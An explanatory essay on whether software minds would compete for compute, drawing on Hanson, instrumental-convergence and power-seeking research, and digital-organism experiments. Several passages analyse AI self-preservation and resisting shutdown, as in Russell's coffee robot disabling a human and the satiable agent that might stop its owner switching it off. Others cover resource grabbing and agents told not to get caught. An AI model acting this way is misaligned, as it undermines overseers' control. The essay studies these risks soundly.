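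Hanson doubted that the families would grow very large. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observed that both species and human organisations enforce loyalty well on a small scale but much less well on a large one. Copies that adapt to different jobs drift apart, and detecting and correcting the drift may take a lot of resources. Keeping the copies identical avoids this, but the group then loses whatever each could have learned from its own job. He added that even copies that agree perfectly about values can still coordinate quite poorly.

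He also thought that property and contracts would achieve most of the gains more easily. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to stop running when it could no longer pay. Some emulations would accept such terms more peacefully than others, but none would need to be devoted to the group.

The dispute is partly about scale. A company that runs ten thousand copies of one model already has something like a small superorganism, assuming the copies share a goal and their instructions don't set them against each other. It is much harder to believe that all the world's software would limit its copying in the same way.

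### Could anyone enforce a limit?

A government might limit copying if copies or their owners won't. In a 1994 essay, Hanson doubted that bans would work. He argued that some country would eventually allow emulations, and that people elsewhere might use encryption to copy them in secret. He preferred to tax copies and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. Another option is a minimum wage, which he agreed could force wages up.

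Theft makes limits on copying harder to enforce, because a thief can keep copying a stolen file while its owner is trying to limit the number of copies. Hanson warned that an emulation that lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies doing forced labour in hidden places.

Shulman put more weight on rivalry between countries. If economies run by emulations doubled in weeks, a country that permitted unlimited copying could soon overtake those that restricted it, and the others might drop their limits to keep up. He thought only some form of world government could resist that pressure, but that superorganisms might make one easier to build. Two countries that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side, and regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't carry military secrets home.

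A limit on how many copies of a model can run looks easier to enforce than a limit on stored model files. A stolen model fits on a disk that is easy to hide, but running ten thousand copies takes a data centre, which an inspector can find without examining any software. A few dozen copies spread across rented machines would be much harder to notice, so a limit on running copies might prevent a population explosion without stopping every unauthorised copy.

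### Would anyone want the copies?

Hanson compared an emulation considering making a copy to a parent considering having a child, and said it was hard to predict whether emulations would value copies more or less than people value children. Copying can use up a surplus even if most emulations don't want copies. If 999 out of 1,000 software lawyers refuse, the one that agrees can still supply the whole market within weeks, provided there are enough machines to run the copies. A few human couples who want very large families have no comparable effect, because each child takes about twenty years to raise.

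If somebody owns a piece of software, its wishes may not affect whether it is copied. If Mark Pagel is right that computers have no wish to survive, they presumably don't want copies of themselves either, but a company will still make the copies if it can sell their work.

The surplus would also disappear if one software entity could do thousands of jobs at once and had no use for copies, a possibility raised in a 1999 reply to Hanson, also titled *Re: Uploaded memories*. There might be fewer entities, but one that did the work of a thousand lawyers would need roughly as much compute as a thousand separate software lawyers, apart from some savings through shared memory. Owners would expand it for as long as another job paid more than it cost, until no surplus per job remained.

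Copies may also be temporary. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay inspired by *The Age of Em*, describes copies that finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life at very low speed. Retired copies would use very little processor time, though each would still need storage. The essay says digital people could have no material needs except computing resources, but also that their growing numbers might drive them out of the solar system in search of energy and metal.

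Hanson expected that if some emulations made copies simply because they liked having them, they would become numerous for a while, then lose both wealth and numbers to lineages that copied only when it was a good investment. He assumed that copies would vary and that selection would act on them. His argument also implies that emulations would have few luxuries but would not become as poor as possible, since a worker too poor to be productive can't pay its rent.

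### How many copies, and how much compute?

OpenAI's machines could already run 7 million digital workers, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. That is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. One step in the calculation divides a supply of 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) by the 800,000 to 8 million that GPT-5, a model from 2025, would use in an eight-hour day. This step alone gives a range of 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

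*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2025), by Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives a longer forecast. Shiller counts AI systems that show enough of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. A system can count without being conscious. Many of today's chatbots and coding tools would not qualify, so his numbers do not cover all running software.

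He made one estimate from demand, by going through possible uses such as virtual friends, teachers and researchers and guessing how many people would adopt each. A separate estimate starts from the supply of AI chips, assumes that a small fraction of it goes to digital minds, and divides by what one mind needs. These are some of the results from Shiller:

| Year | Demand, median | Demand, high estimate | Chips, moderate growth | Chips, optimistic growth |
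|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 13.8 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 284 billion |

Digital minds get 0.01% of the world's AI compute in the moderate column and 0.1% in the optimistic column. The gap between the median and high estimates shows that the uncertainty is huge. Shiller's abstract refers to hundreds of millions of digital minds by 2050, while the report's own summary refers to billions.

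Shiller concludes that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit, and that people's interest and comfort will matter more. This conflicts less with the Malthusian argument than it seems to, because his chip figures are based on very small minds. His benchmark is Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, and his totals imply about 1.4 × 10¹² arithmetic operations a second for each mind. He also cites an estimate of 10¹⁵ for a human brain. If each mind needed that many, his moderate figure for 2050 would drop from 2.3 billion minds to a little over 3 million.

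His conclusion still largely holds after the change, at least for the uses he considers most likely. Running 1.3 billion brain-sized minds at once would take about 4% of the compute in his moderate scenario for 2050, and most of them would not run all the time. He expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, because people don't spend much more time than that with their friends.

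Shiller's disagreement with Hanson is about who wants the copies. Shiller assumes that people will build digital minds to meet human needs, and the need for company is limited by the number of people and the hours in their week. He makes an exception for research, which he thinks could use almost unlimited computing. The Malthusian argument is stronger there, since owners would keep adding digital researchers as long as each one's discoveries were worth more than its running cost.

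Shiller also considers "free agents", systems that pursue their own aims with little oversight and might earn money for themselves. He expects relatively few, because they would be risky and nobody has a clear reason to build them. But he notes that without regulation some might reproduce, "which could lead to very large numbers". His model does not include reproduction, so its totals don't account for free agents that spend their earnings on copies of themselves.

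## Whether entities that never evolved would want more resources

A software entity that acts on its own behalf would compete for compute only if it had a reason to want it. Software did not evolve under scarcity, so any desire it has for more resources must have come from something else.

### Drives that came from natural selection

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 Scientific American article that intelligence, like horns, helps an animal get what it wants but doesn't make it want to dominate others. They argued that people confuse intelligence with ambition because intelligence helped our primate ancestors rise within their groups.

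LeCun and Zador concluded from evidence about other intelligent animals that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely and have no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either.

Elephants show that a clever animal need not want to rule others. They are weaker evidence about resources, since an elephant with no interest in rank still eats an enormous amount. Even if evolution gave humans their ambition, something else could give machines a similar one, just as natural selection gave birds wings and engineers put wings on aeroplanes because they are useful for flying.

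Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, goes into more detail in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. Evolution selected whole organisms that lived long enough to reproduce, so animal minds developed to serve survival and reproduction. Training instead adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on some task, and developers choose designs, training methods and datasets by how useful the results are. None of these steps normally rewards a system for lasting longer or holding more hardware.

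Drexler compares developing AI systems to breeding domestic animals. Breeders chose cattle for docility and milk, and the cattle became worse at surviving in the wild. He expects similar pressure to produce AI systems that please people. He considers this dangerous in its own way, but a system that flatters its users need not want more computing resources.

Much of what an organism has to do is optional for software. A translation program can start up for one sentence and then shut down without becoming worse at translating. Even a system that learns from long experience doesn't need a self to protect. Drexler gives the example of a fleet of machines that share what each has learned through common updates, so the knowledge lasts even if no particular machine does.

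He accepts that AI systems might learn to seek resources, by trial and error in some environments or by imitating people, or might seek them because a developer built them to hold on to a goal. He thinks developers can deal with these cases, since each depends on particular choices. He adds that his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous, whereas he only has to show that some designs would not be.

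Drexler's argument is a fair reply to anyone who calls the danger inevitable. It is less reassuring about competition, where a few exceptions can matter a great deal. In Hanson's example, copies of one software lawyer who agrees to be copied can fill the whole market. Drexler's argument is also weakest for programs that reproduce, because selection could then act on them much as it does on organisms.

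### Resources as a means

The main argument on the other side is that a system can have reasons to gather resources without having any instincts. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) summarises it. Imagine a system that always takes whichever action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It has a reason to keep itself running, because it predicts fewer paperclips if someone destroys it. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, because a system with a different goal would make fewer paperclips, and a reason to gather resources, because it can use them to make more.

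Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Compute is an obvious candidate. A software entity can use it to search for proofs if it wants to prove theorems, to simulate drugs if it wants to cure a disease, or to write to voters if it wants to win elections. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that a machine working on the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn the Earth into computers to search for a proof.

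LeCun and Zador's article set off an argument about this on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby has a small chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If that chance is 1%, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of delivering the coffee from 99% to 100%. Nothing in its reward counts against pressing, so the best plan includes it. Russell pointed out that the robot doesn't need hatred, a survival instinct or a desire for power to press the button.

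LeCun replied that the robot's interest in its own survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, and that people can then switch it off. His argument holds for that robot because its goal is small. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that agents with broader goals would have instrumental goals on a much larger scale and for much longer. For example, a robot with the goal of keeping an office supplied with coffee would never finish.

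His main reply was that nobody would be stupid enough to build a very powerful machine with an open-ended goal and no safeguards. He argued that just as car makers include brakes, AI developers would include terms in the objective that rule out harming people, and a way to add more terms later. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks when the bad effects became clear. Russell took this as support for his own view, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and corrected it only afterwards.

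Zador objected to the coffee problem, arguing that a robot that attacks people runs a considerable risk of retaliation, so attacking them is unlikely to be its best plan. Russell answered that attacking was the best plan in the problem as he had defined it. Both were right, because Zador had in effect added a risk that Russell's problem left out. With that risk included, the best plan depends on how likely retaliation is and how much the robot would lose from it.

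LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate each other? But an animal that lives mostly alone may have little to gain from dominating others, and if so, Russell's argument wouldn't predict it to try.

Another of LeCun's replies is now out of date. He said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to any objective. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes language-model agents that plan towards a user's objective and revise the plan as results come in.

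Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the dispute came down to whether people could give machines the right goals. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not, given what was at stake. LeCun said he understood the coffee argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where engineers were both brilliant and foolish. Drexler likewise accepts instrumental convergence for systems that act on final goals of their own, but doubts that developers need to build them. So neither LeCun nor Drexler gives a reason to think that an agent with an open-ended goal would have no use for more compute.

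### Taking from places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The model's world consists of separate regions, and the agent cares about the final state of some regions but not others. It can use resources in any region, and some of its actions yield further resources. They call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it gives back the resources it uses and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually return more energy than it took to make them.

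"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves that if an agent can gain more resources than it uses in a region it doesn't care about, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan takes something from that region. An agent that cares a little about the region still takes the resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

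In a small example called the "Bit Universe", each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in region A and doesn't care about region B.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 |
| Best result without touching B | 1 1 and two burnt bits | 1 0 1 1 |
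| Best result overall | 1 1 1 1 | four burnt bits |

The agent can change all four bits of region A if it burns all of region B, but only two if it leaves B alone, because it then has to burn the other two. It isn't hostile to B, and would burn it even if the pattern there were somebody's life's work.

The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who already found Omohundro convincing will think them trivial. But the model makes clear what the conclusion depends on. The agent finds the best plan effortlessly, and it is outside the world it acts on, so it needs no resources to run and can't be attacked unless someone adds a special rule. Any other agents are just predictable parts of that world. The agent also judges a plan only by the final state of the regions, so it can't dislike the act of taking things.

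### Counting where a choice can lead

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what is best for most possible goals. It uses Markov decision processes, which are maps of possible states where each action moves the agent between states and each state has a reward.

Take an agent at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, A. The right branch leads to a junction from which the agent can go to B, C or D. Wherever it ends up, it stays for good. Nobody knows its goal, so give each end state a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four then has a one in four chance of having the highest reward. The agent should go left if A has the highest reward, and right if B, C or D does, so

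P(right is best) = 3/4.

With 999 end states on the right, the probability would be 99.9%.

Turner and colleagues' general result doesn't require independent rewards. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to states. If the rewards are 10, 7, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to A, B, C and D. The 10 goes to A in 6 of these and to the right branch (B, C or D) in the other 18. Most assignments favour the right branch for any four different rewards.

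If A stands for being switched off, and B, C and D for things the agent could do while on, then staying on is best for most goals. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of end states open. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best for most possible goals, including many unrelated to the game's score.

Their measure of power is roughly how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck at A can expect 0.5, while an agent at the junction can expect 0.75, the average value of the highest of three such rewards.

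The result has several limits:

- It depends on the agent being patient. One that cared only about its very next reward would have no tendency to go right, because the junction and A are equally likely to have the higher immediate reward.
- It covers only agents that always choose the best action, in worlds with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to real systems, but they haven't proved it.
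- It concerns the number of end states an agent can reach, which isn't quite the same as resources. That patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture in the paper, not a theorem.

Developers also don't pick rewards at random. If they reward the robot for switching itself off when asked, then A may well be the best state. According to Tarsney's summary, Thorstad concludes in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that theorems of this kind give no strong support to fears of catastrophe. The fork does show that an agent can have reason to keep its options open without any inherited drive, but it doesn't show how often real agents will face such forks or what their goals will be.

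### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Most people would find a billion dollars useful, but few try to become billionaires. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow uses this example to distinguish two claims that people often conflate when arguing about AI: that resources would be useful to an agent if it had them, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. The second also depends on the effort required, the risk of failure and what else the agent could be doing. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would only delay the delivery.

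To test the claim about what is rational to pursue, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds that in a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. In one of his examples, the probabilities that the agent chooses each of three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%.

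He also finds that when choices come in sequence, the agent is likely in many simple cases to preserve its current desires, because its future self will then choose what it now wants. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The agent also tends to prefer options that lead to more choices later. Suppose someone offers it ten different prizes, one a day, and it can accept only one. It takes the first day's prize only if it prefers that prize to the other nine. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, it waits with probability 9/10. The same reasoning applies at the fork, so Gallow and Turner agree on this point despite the contrasting titles of their papers.

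But Gallow denies that a preference for more choices is a preference for resources or survival. His example is a game of Russian roulette. Each round, the agent can either play, with a one in six chance of death, or take a safe option that ends the game. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately and all the others begin by playing, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Resources also differ from choices, since a software entity that signed a ten-year contract in return for a thousand GPUs would have more compute but perhaps fewer choices.

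Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that the cost would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a cost is just something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. One might object that he is only partly right, because some costs come from the goal itself and can be recognized without knowing what the agent desires. An agent that can get a GPU with a minute's work instead of a year's has more time left for almost any goal. But greater ability doesn't reduce the cost if the agent dislikes the act of taking resources.

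Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence against Gallow and Thorstad. He describes an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. A resource might enlarge this set in every direction, letting the agent do at least slightly better at anything it attempts. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would want such a resource and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute come close to being such resources, though he admits that the claim is quite idealised.

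Tarsney's conclusion differs from Gallow's partly because they count outcomes differently. For Tarsney, an agent that gains compute and leaves it idle can end up with the same outcome as if it had never gained it, so having more can't hurt. Gallow treats these as different outcomes, so an agent with random desires might prefer not to have the compute. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. That seems right for an agent whose goals are completely unknown, but developers can train an agent to dislike taking what isn't its own.

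Even on Tarsney's account, it isn't always clear which of two positions gives an agent more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
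|---|---|---|
| Happy with any outcome but one | 100% chance of being happy | about 92% |
| Happy with only one outcome | about 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. Someone who didn't know a rational agent's goals couldn't say which option it would choose.

Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. It predicts less in a crowded world like the present one, where grabbing power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want. Nate Sharadin's more basic objection, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, concerns the assumption that resources "promote" an agent's goals. He doubts that existing accounts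 of what it means to promote a goal support the argument's conclusions about danger.

### Goals that a little will satisfy

Whether an agent would pay or fight for more resources depends heavily on how much good the next unit would do it. Suppose an agent with r units of compute achieves its goal to the degree

U = 1 − 2^(−r),

where 0 is total failure and 1 is complete success. One unit gives it 0.5, two give it 0.75, and each further unit halves the remaining shortfall. This is a satiable goal, because a limited amount of compute achieves nearly all of it.

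With 10 units, the agent is at about 0.9990. An eleventh would bring it to about 0.9995. If seizing that unit carried a 0.1% risk of losing everything it has, its expected result would be 0.999 × 0.9995, or about 0.9985, which is worse than the 0.9990 it would keep by leaving the unit alone.

An agent whose success grows in proportion to its compute would behave very differently. The table shows the largest risk of losing everything that each agent should accept for one more unit of compute.

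| Units it has | Satiable goal | Goal that grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.00005% | 5% |

When both agents have few resources, they are about equally willing to risk ruin for more. With 20 units, the agent with the satiable goal would accept almost no risk to get more, while the other would still accept a one in 21 chance of ruin. So a satiable goal makes an agent cautious only once it has enough, and its owner could undo much of the benefit by keeping it short of compute.

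The satiable agent would still take an eleventh unit, or a hundredth, if it gave up nothing and risked nothing to get it, because each extra unit brings a tiny gain. An agent in the Bit Universe with a satiable goal could therefore still use up a region it didn't care about, provided that nobody could punish it and it lost nothing by doing so. In the example, the agent leaves other people's resources alone because taking them carries a 0.1% risk and it has something to lose.

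It might also try harder to keep what it has than to get more. If there is a 1% chance that someone will take all 10 of its units, removing that threat is worth about 0.01 to it, roughly 20 times as much as an eleventh unit. Tarsney's easy-to-please agent similarly cares most about avoiding the few bad outcomes. An agent like this might never start a fight over new hardware but still try hard to stop its owner from switching it off.

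An agent may want more resources even if its goal sounds like one it could finish. For example, an agent that has proved a theorem could spend more compute on checking the proof, and then on checking the check. One proposed solution, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, is to build agents that accept any good enough plan instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that this may not be safe either, because one good enough plan is to build a powerful agent that does the job without this restraint.

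Satiable goals also limit how much each entity wants, but not how many entities there are. A thousand entities that each want 10 units want 10,000 in total, and if they don't have enough resources, they fall in the part of the table where large risks are worth taking.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about conflict with humans, which is that an AI might want power but not enough to destroy anyone for it. They compare it to a state that seeks power without trying to wipe out all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. In terms of the example, such an agent loses something by harming others, and if it already has plenty, even a small loss can outweigh the value of one more unit.

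### Habits learned from human text

LeCun and Zador were right that AI systems never went through natural selection, but language models learn from text written by people whose ancestors did. To predict what a trader, a refugee or a miser will write in a shortage, a model has to capture how such people think. It may then act similarly when running as an agent.

Language models learn from examples of people who want to go on living and who seek power and resources. Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel" and treats it as a complication for his own argument. He thinks it can produce troublesome behaviour. But he also thinks a learned pattern is easier to change than a drive around which a whole organism developed, and that the pattern appears only when the context calls for it. A model that hoards grain when playing a merchant in a famine may give it away when playing a monk, because people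 have written about both.

If he is right, imitation should make agents' behavior more variable more than it makes them greedy. Operators would still have a problem, because they may not know which features of a task will lead an agent to imitate the merchant. A warning that the budget is running low might do so, since many stories about scarcity open in a similar way.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites evidence that training can make language models express a greater desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously. But what a model writes about its desires is weak evidence of what it would do, because a model asked about its ambitions as an AI may simply continue one of the many stories people have written about power-hungry computers.

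Such answers also don't show whether a model is imitating people or reasoning instrumentally. It might ask for more compute because a person in its place would, or because it has worked out that compute would help with its task. Experiments that give language-model agents limited supplies can have the same problem, showing how agents behave in a shortage but not why. An experimenter could test this by offering an agent extra compute that plainly can't help. An agent that only reasons about its task would have no reason to take it, but one that imitates human hoarding might take it anyway. Another test would keep the real supply the same and change only the story around it, from plenty to famine. If the agent's behaviour changed even though it knew the true supply, imitation would be the more likely explanation.

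How developers can stop an agent from hoarding compute depends on why it hoards. If it hoards from habit, further training on better examples might be enough. If it hoards because more compute serves its goal, removing the habit won't remove that reason, and developers would have to change the goal or make hoarding hinder that goal more than it helps.

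## What happens when programs reproduce and compete for processor time

A program can take resources from other programs even if it has no goals and has learned nothing from people. It only needs code that gets it copied more often than they are. Since about 1990, researchers have studied this with digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves, occasionally with errors. They have no bodies and start with no instincts, so they are the closest available test of how life made only of information would behave.

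### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a simulated computer he designed for programs that reproduce and compete. He treated processor time as their energy and memory as their living space. The memory had room for 60,000 instructions, and Ray started with a single 80-instruction program, which he called the ancestor.

The ancestor did nothing except copy itself. It found its own beginning and end, subtracted one position from the other to get its length, and reserved a block of memory that long. Then it copied its instructions into the block one at a time and released the copy as a separate program. The first copy took 839 steps.

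Two routines controlled the resources. The "slicer" gave each program a short turn on the processor. Once the memory was 80% full, the "reaper" started removing programs, generally the oldest first, although a program that made errors moved closer to the front of the queue. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without the reaper the programs would live forever and leave no room for new ones. Nobody scored the programs or chose which ones to keep. The system flipped a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so some offspring differed from their parents.

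The ancestor's descendants filled the memory with about 375 programs in 400,000 steps, or roughly two minutes on Ray's laptop. The population had reached a Malthusian limit, even though the programs had no desire to reproduce. After that, most programs had time to copy themselves only once before the reaper removed them.

When every program got equally long turns, shorter programs finished copying themselves sooner and left more descendants. In one trial without mutations, programs of 79 instructions eliminated programs of 93 within about 6 million steps. This advantage depended on how Ray divided processor time. When he gave longer programs proportionally more time, program length stayed at around 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps, then abruptly rose to between 400 and 800.

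### Parasites and resistant hosts

The best-known result in Tierra began with one flipped bit. Programs used short patterns of 0s and 1s to mark their parts. In the ancestor, 1100 marked the start of the copying code and 1110 marked the end of the program, so flipping the third bit turned the first marker into the second. A program with this error found an end marker about halfway through its code, calculated its length as 45 instructions, and copied only those.

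The resulting short program had no copying code. But Tierra let programs read and run each other's instructions, though not overwrite them, so the short program could reproduce as a parasite by using the copying code of a complete program within a few hundred instructions.

The parasites didn't damage their hosts directly, but they used memory and processor time that the hosts could have used. When hosts became scarce, many parasites couldn't find copying code to run. They made errors and the reaper removed them, which gave the hosts room to recover. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, as those of predators and prey often do.

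Some hosts of 79 instructions were resistant. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out. In some runs, a parasite of 51 instructions later overcame this resistance.

Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite spent its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, some of which evolved to reproduce only when they lay next to similar programs. Cheaters of just 27 instructions then appeared between these cooperating programs and took control of the processor as one cooperator passed it to the next.

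Ray's rules made these relationships possible, although he hadn't programmed any of them. If Tierra had also prevented programs from running each other's instructions, the 45-instruction parasite couldn't have reproduced.

### Avida

Avida, a later system, lets an experimenter give extra energy to programs that perform certain calculations. The programs use this energy to copy themselves faster. Chow, Wilke and colleagues used Avida in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004) to test how the supply of resources affects the number of species.

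Chow and colleagues kept the population at 3,000 programs of 100 instructions each, and every newborn replaced an existing program chosen at random. A program could use each of the nine resources only by performing a particular logical operation. The more the other programs used a resource, the less a program gained from it. The researchers varied the rate at which resources flowed in by a factor of about a million, with 25 runs at each rate. Every run began with a program that could copy itself but could not perform any of the nine operations.

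When resources were very scarce, performing an operation didn't yield enough energy to make up for the energy it used, and the programs kept living on the basic energy they all received. At intermediate rates of supply, several species evolved, at most six in any run. In a typical run with six, each species used more of at least one resource than any other species did. A program that could use a neglected resource had an advantage as long as few others used it, so new species could establish themselves.

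At the highest rates, a single species took over. It performed only the simplest operations, because those already provided enough energy for the whole population, and it reproduced faster than its rivals. The nine resources had become almost unlimited, but Avida still had only 3,000 places, so the programs went on competing for those, and the winners were now the ones that copied themselves fastest.

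The results at intermediate rates are more encouraging, because a moderate shortage led programs to specialise in different resources, which reduced the overlap between them. The experiment couldn't show whether they would also have started exploiting each other, since it excluded parasites and predators.

### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida each began with a hand-written program that copied itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random code instead. Its "soup" held 131,072 strings of 64 random characters. Only ten of the 256 possible characters were instructions, and the rest did nothing. In each round, the system joined strings in random pairs and ran each pair as one program, which could rewrite any part of itself. It then split each pair and returned both halves to the soup.

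Programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs. They had no score to maximise, and a successful program wrote itself over its partner, using the partner's 64 characters as free space. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues arranged the programs on a grid where each could interact only with near neighbours, different kinds of self-copying program competed for territory. In a version based on the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s, several kinds coexisted for a while until more robust ones displaced them.

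Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the first replicators (programs that copy themselves) arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other. Knierim, Versari and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, doubt this in *BFF* (2026). They built a detector that could recognise a replicator before it had spread. On average, the soup of interacting programs produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs. Completely random strings took 29 million, but random strings with a better mix of characters took only 94,000. Interaction between programs therefore isn't an especially good way to find a replicator, but a replicator needs it to spread, because it multiplies by overwriting other programs.

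Replicators don't appear in every programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, and found none after billions of executions. The shortest replicator they could write by hand in SUBLEQ was 60 characters long, probably too long to arise by chance. When they added a handwritten one to the soup, its copies often took over quickly.

### From digital organisms to AI

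These experiments show that programs can exploit each other for scarce memory and processor time without bodies, hunger or instincts. LeCun and Zador's argument that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals may hold for software that people train and copy, but software that copies itself with variations can itself evolve.

The experiments provide evidence about which programs spread, but much less about planning or power. The 45-instruction parasite didn't know that its host existed, so it couldn't want the host's memory, offer a trade, or foresee that too many parasites would leave none of them with a host. No program in these systems gathered resources because it expected to need them for a later goal. A program that reasons might behave better or worse than one that doesn't.

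Ordinary software also evolves much less readily than Tierra's programs did, because almost any random change to most machine code breaks the program. Ray designed a language of only 32 instructions to make useful mutations more likely. He also ran the programs on a simulated machine, partly because he worried that programs evolving on real computers could become viruses that were hard to eradicate. Existing viruses could copy themselves, but he thought they were unlikely to evolve.

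### The case that selection favours selfish AI

AI companies don't wait for random errors to improve their products, but they do keep some designs and drop others. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that this is enough for natural selection. He relied on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
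- Some variants spread more than others.

AI products seem to meet all three conditions. Companies offer many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever works for their competitors. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which abandoned Internet Explorer and built its successor on the technology behind Google's Chrome. Chrome's design spread to a rival's product even though no browser had copied itself.

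Hendrycks also argued that selection tends to produce selfishness. He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. The definition is broad enough that, he says, an AI that puts someone out of work is often selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, applies the word to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less understandable successors. Neither example requires an AI that wants more compute for itself.

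In a more worrying example, Hendrycks supposes that one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will generally do better. Other companies then have to copy the second company's approach or lose business, and over time the market fills with agents that deceive people and gain power. One careful developer can't prevent this if its rivals' agents win the customers. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could eventually take minutes, so selection could achieve in a year what takes thousands of years in nature.

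He cites an equation by the geneticist George Price as the formal basis for applying Darwin's theory outside biology. If copies inherit a trait exactly, then

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z measures how much of the trait an individual has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The equation has no term for genes, so it works for software as well as for animals.

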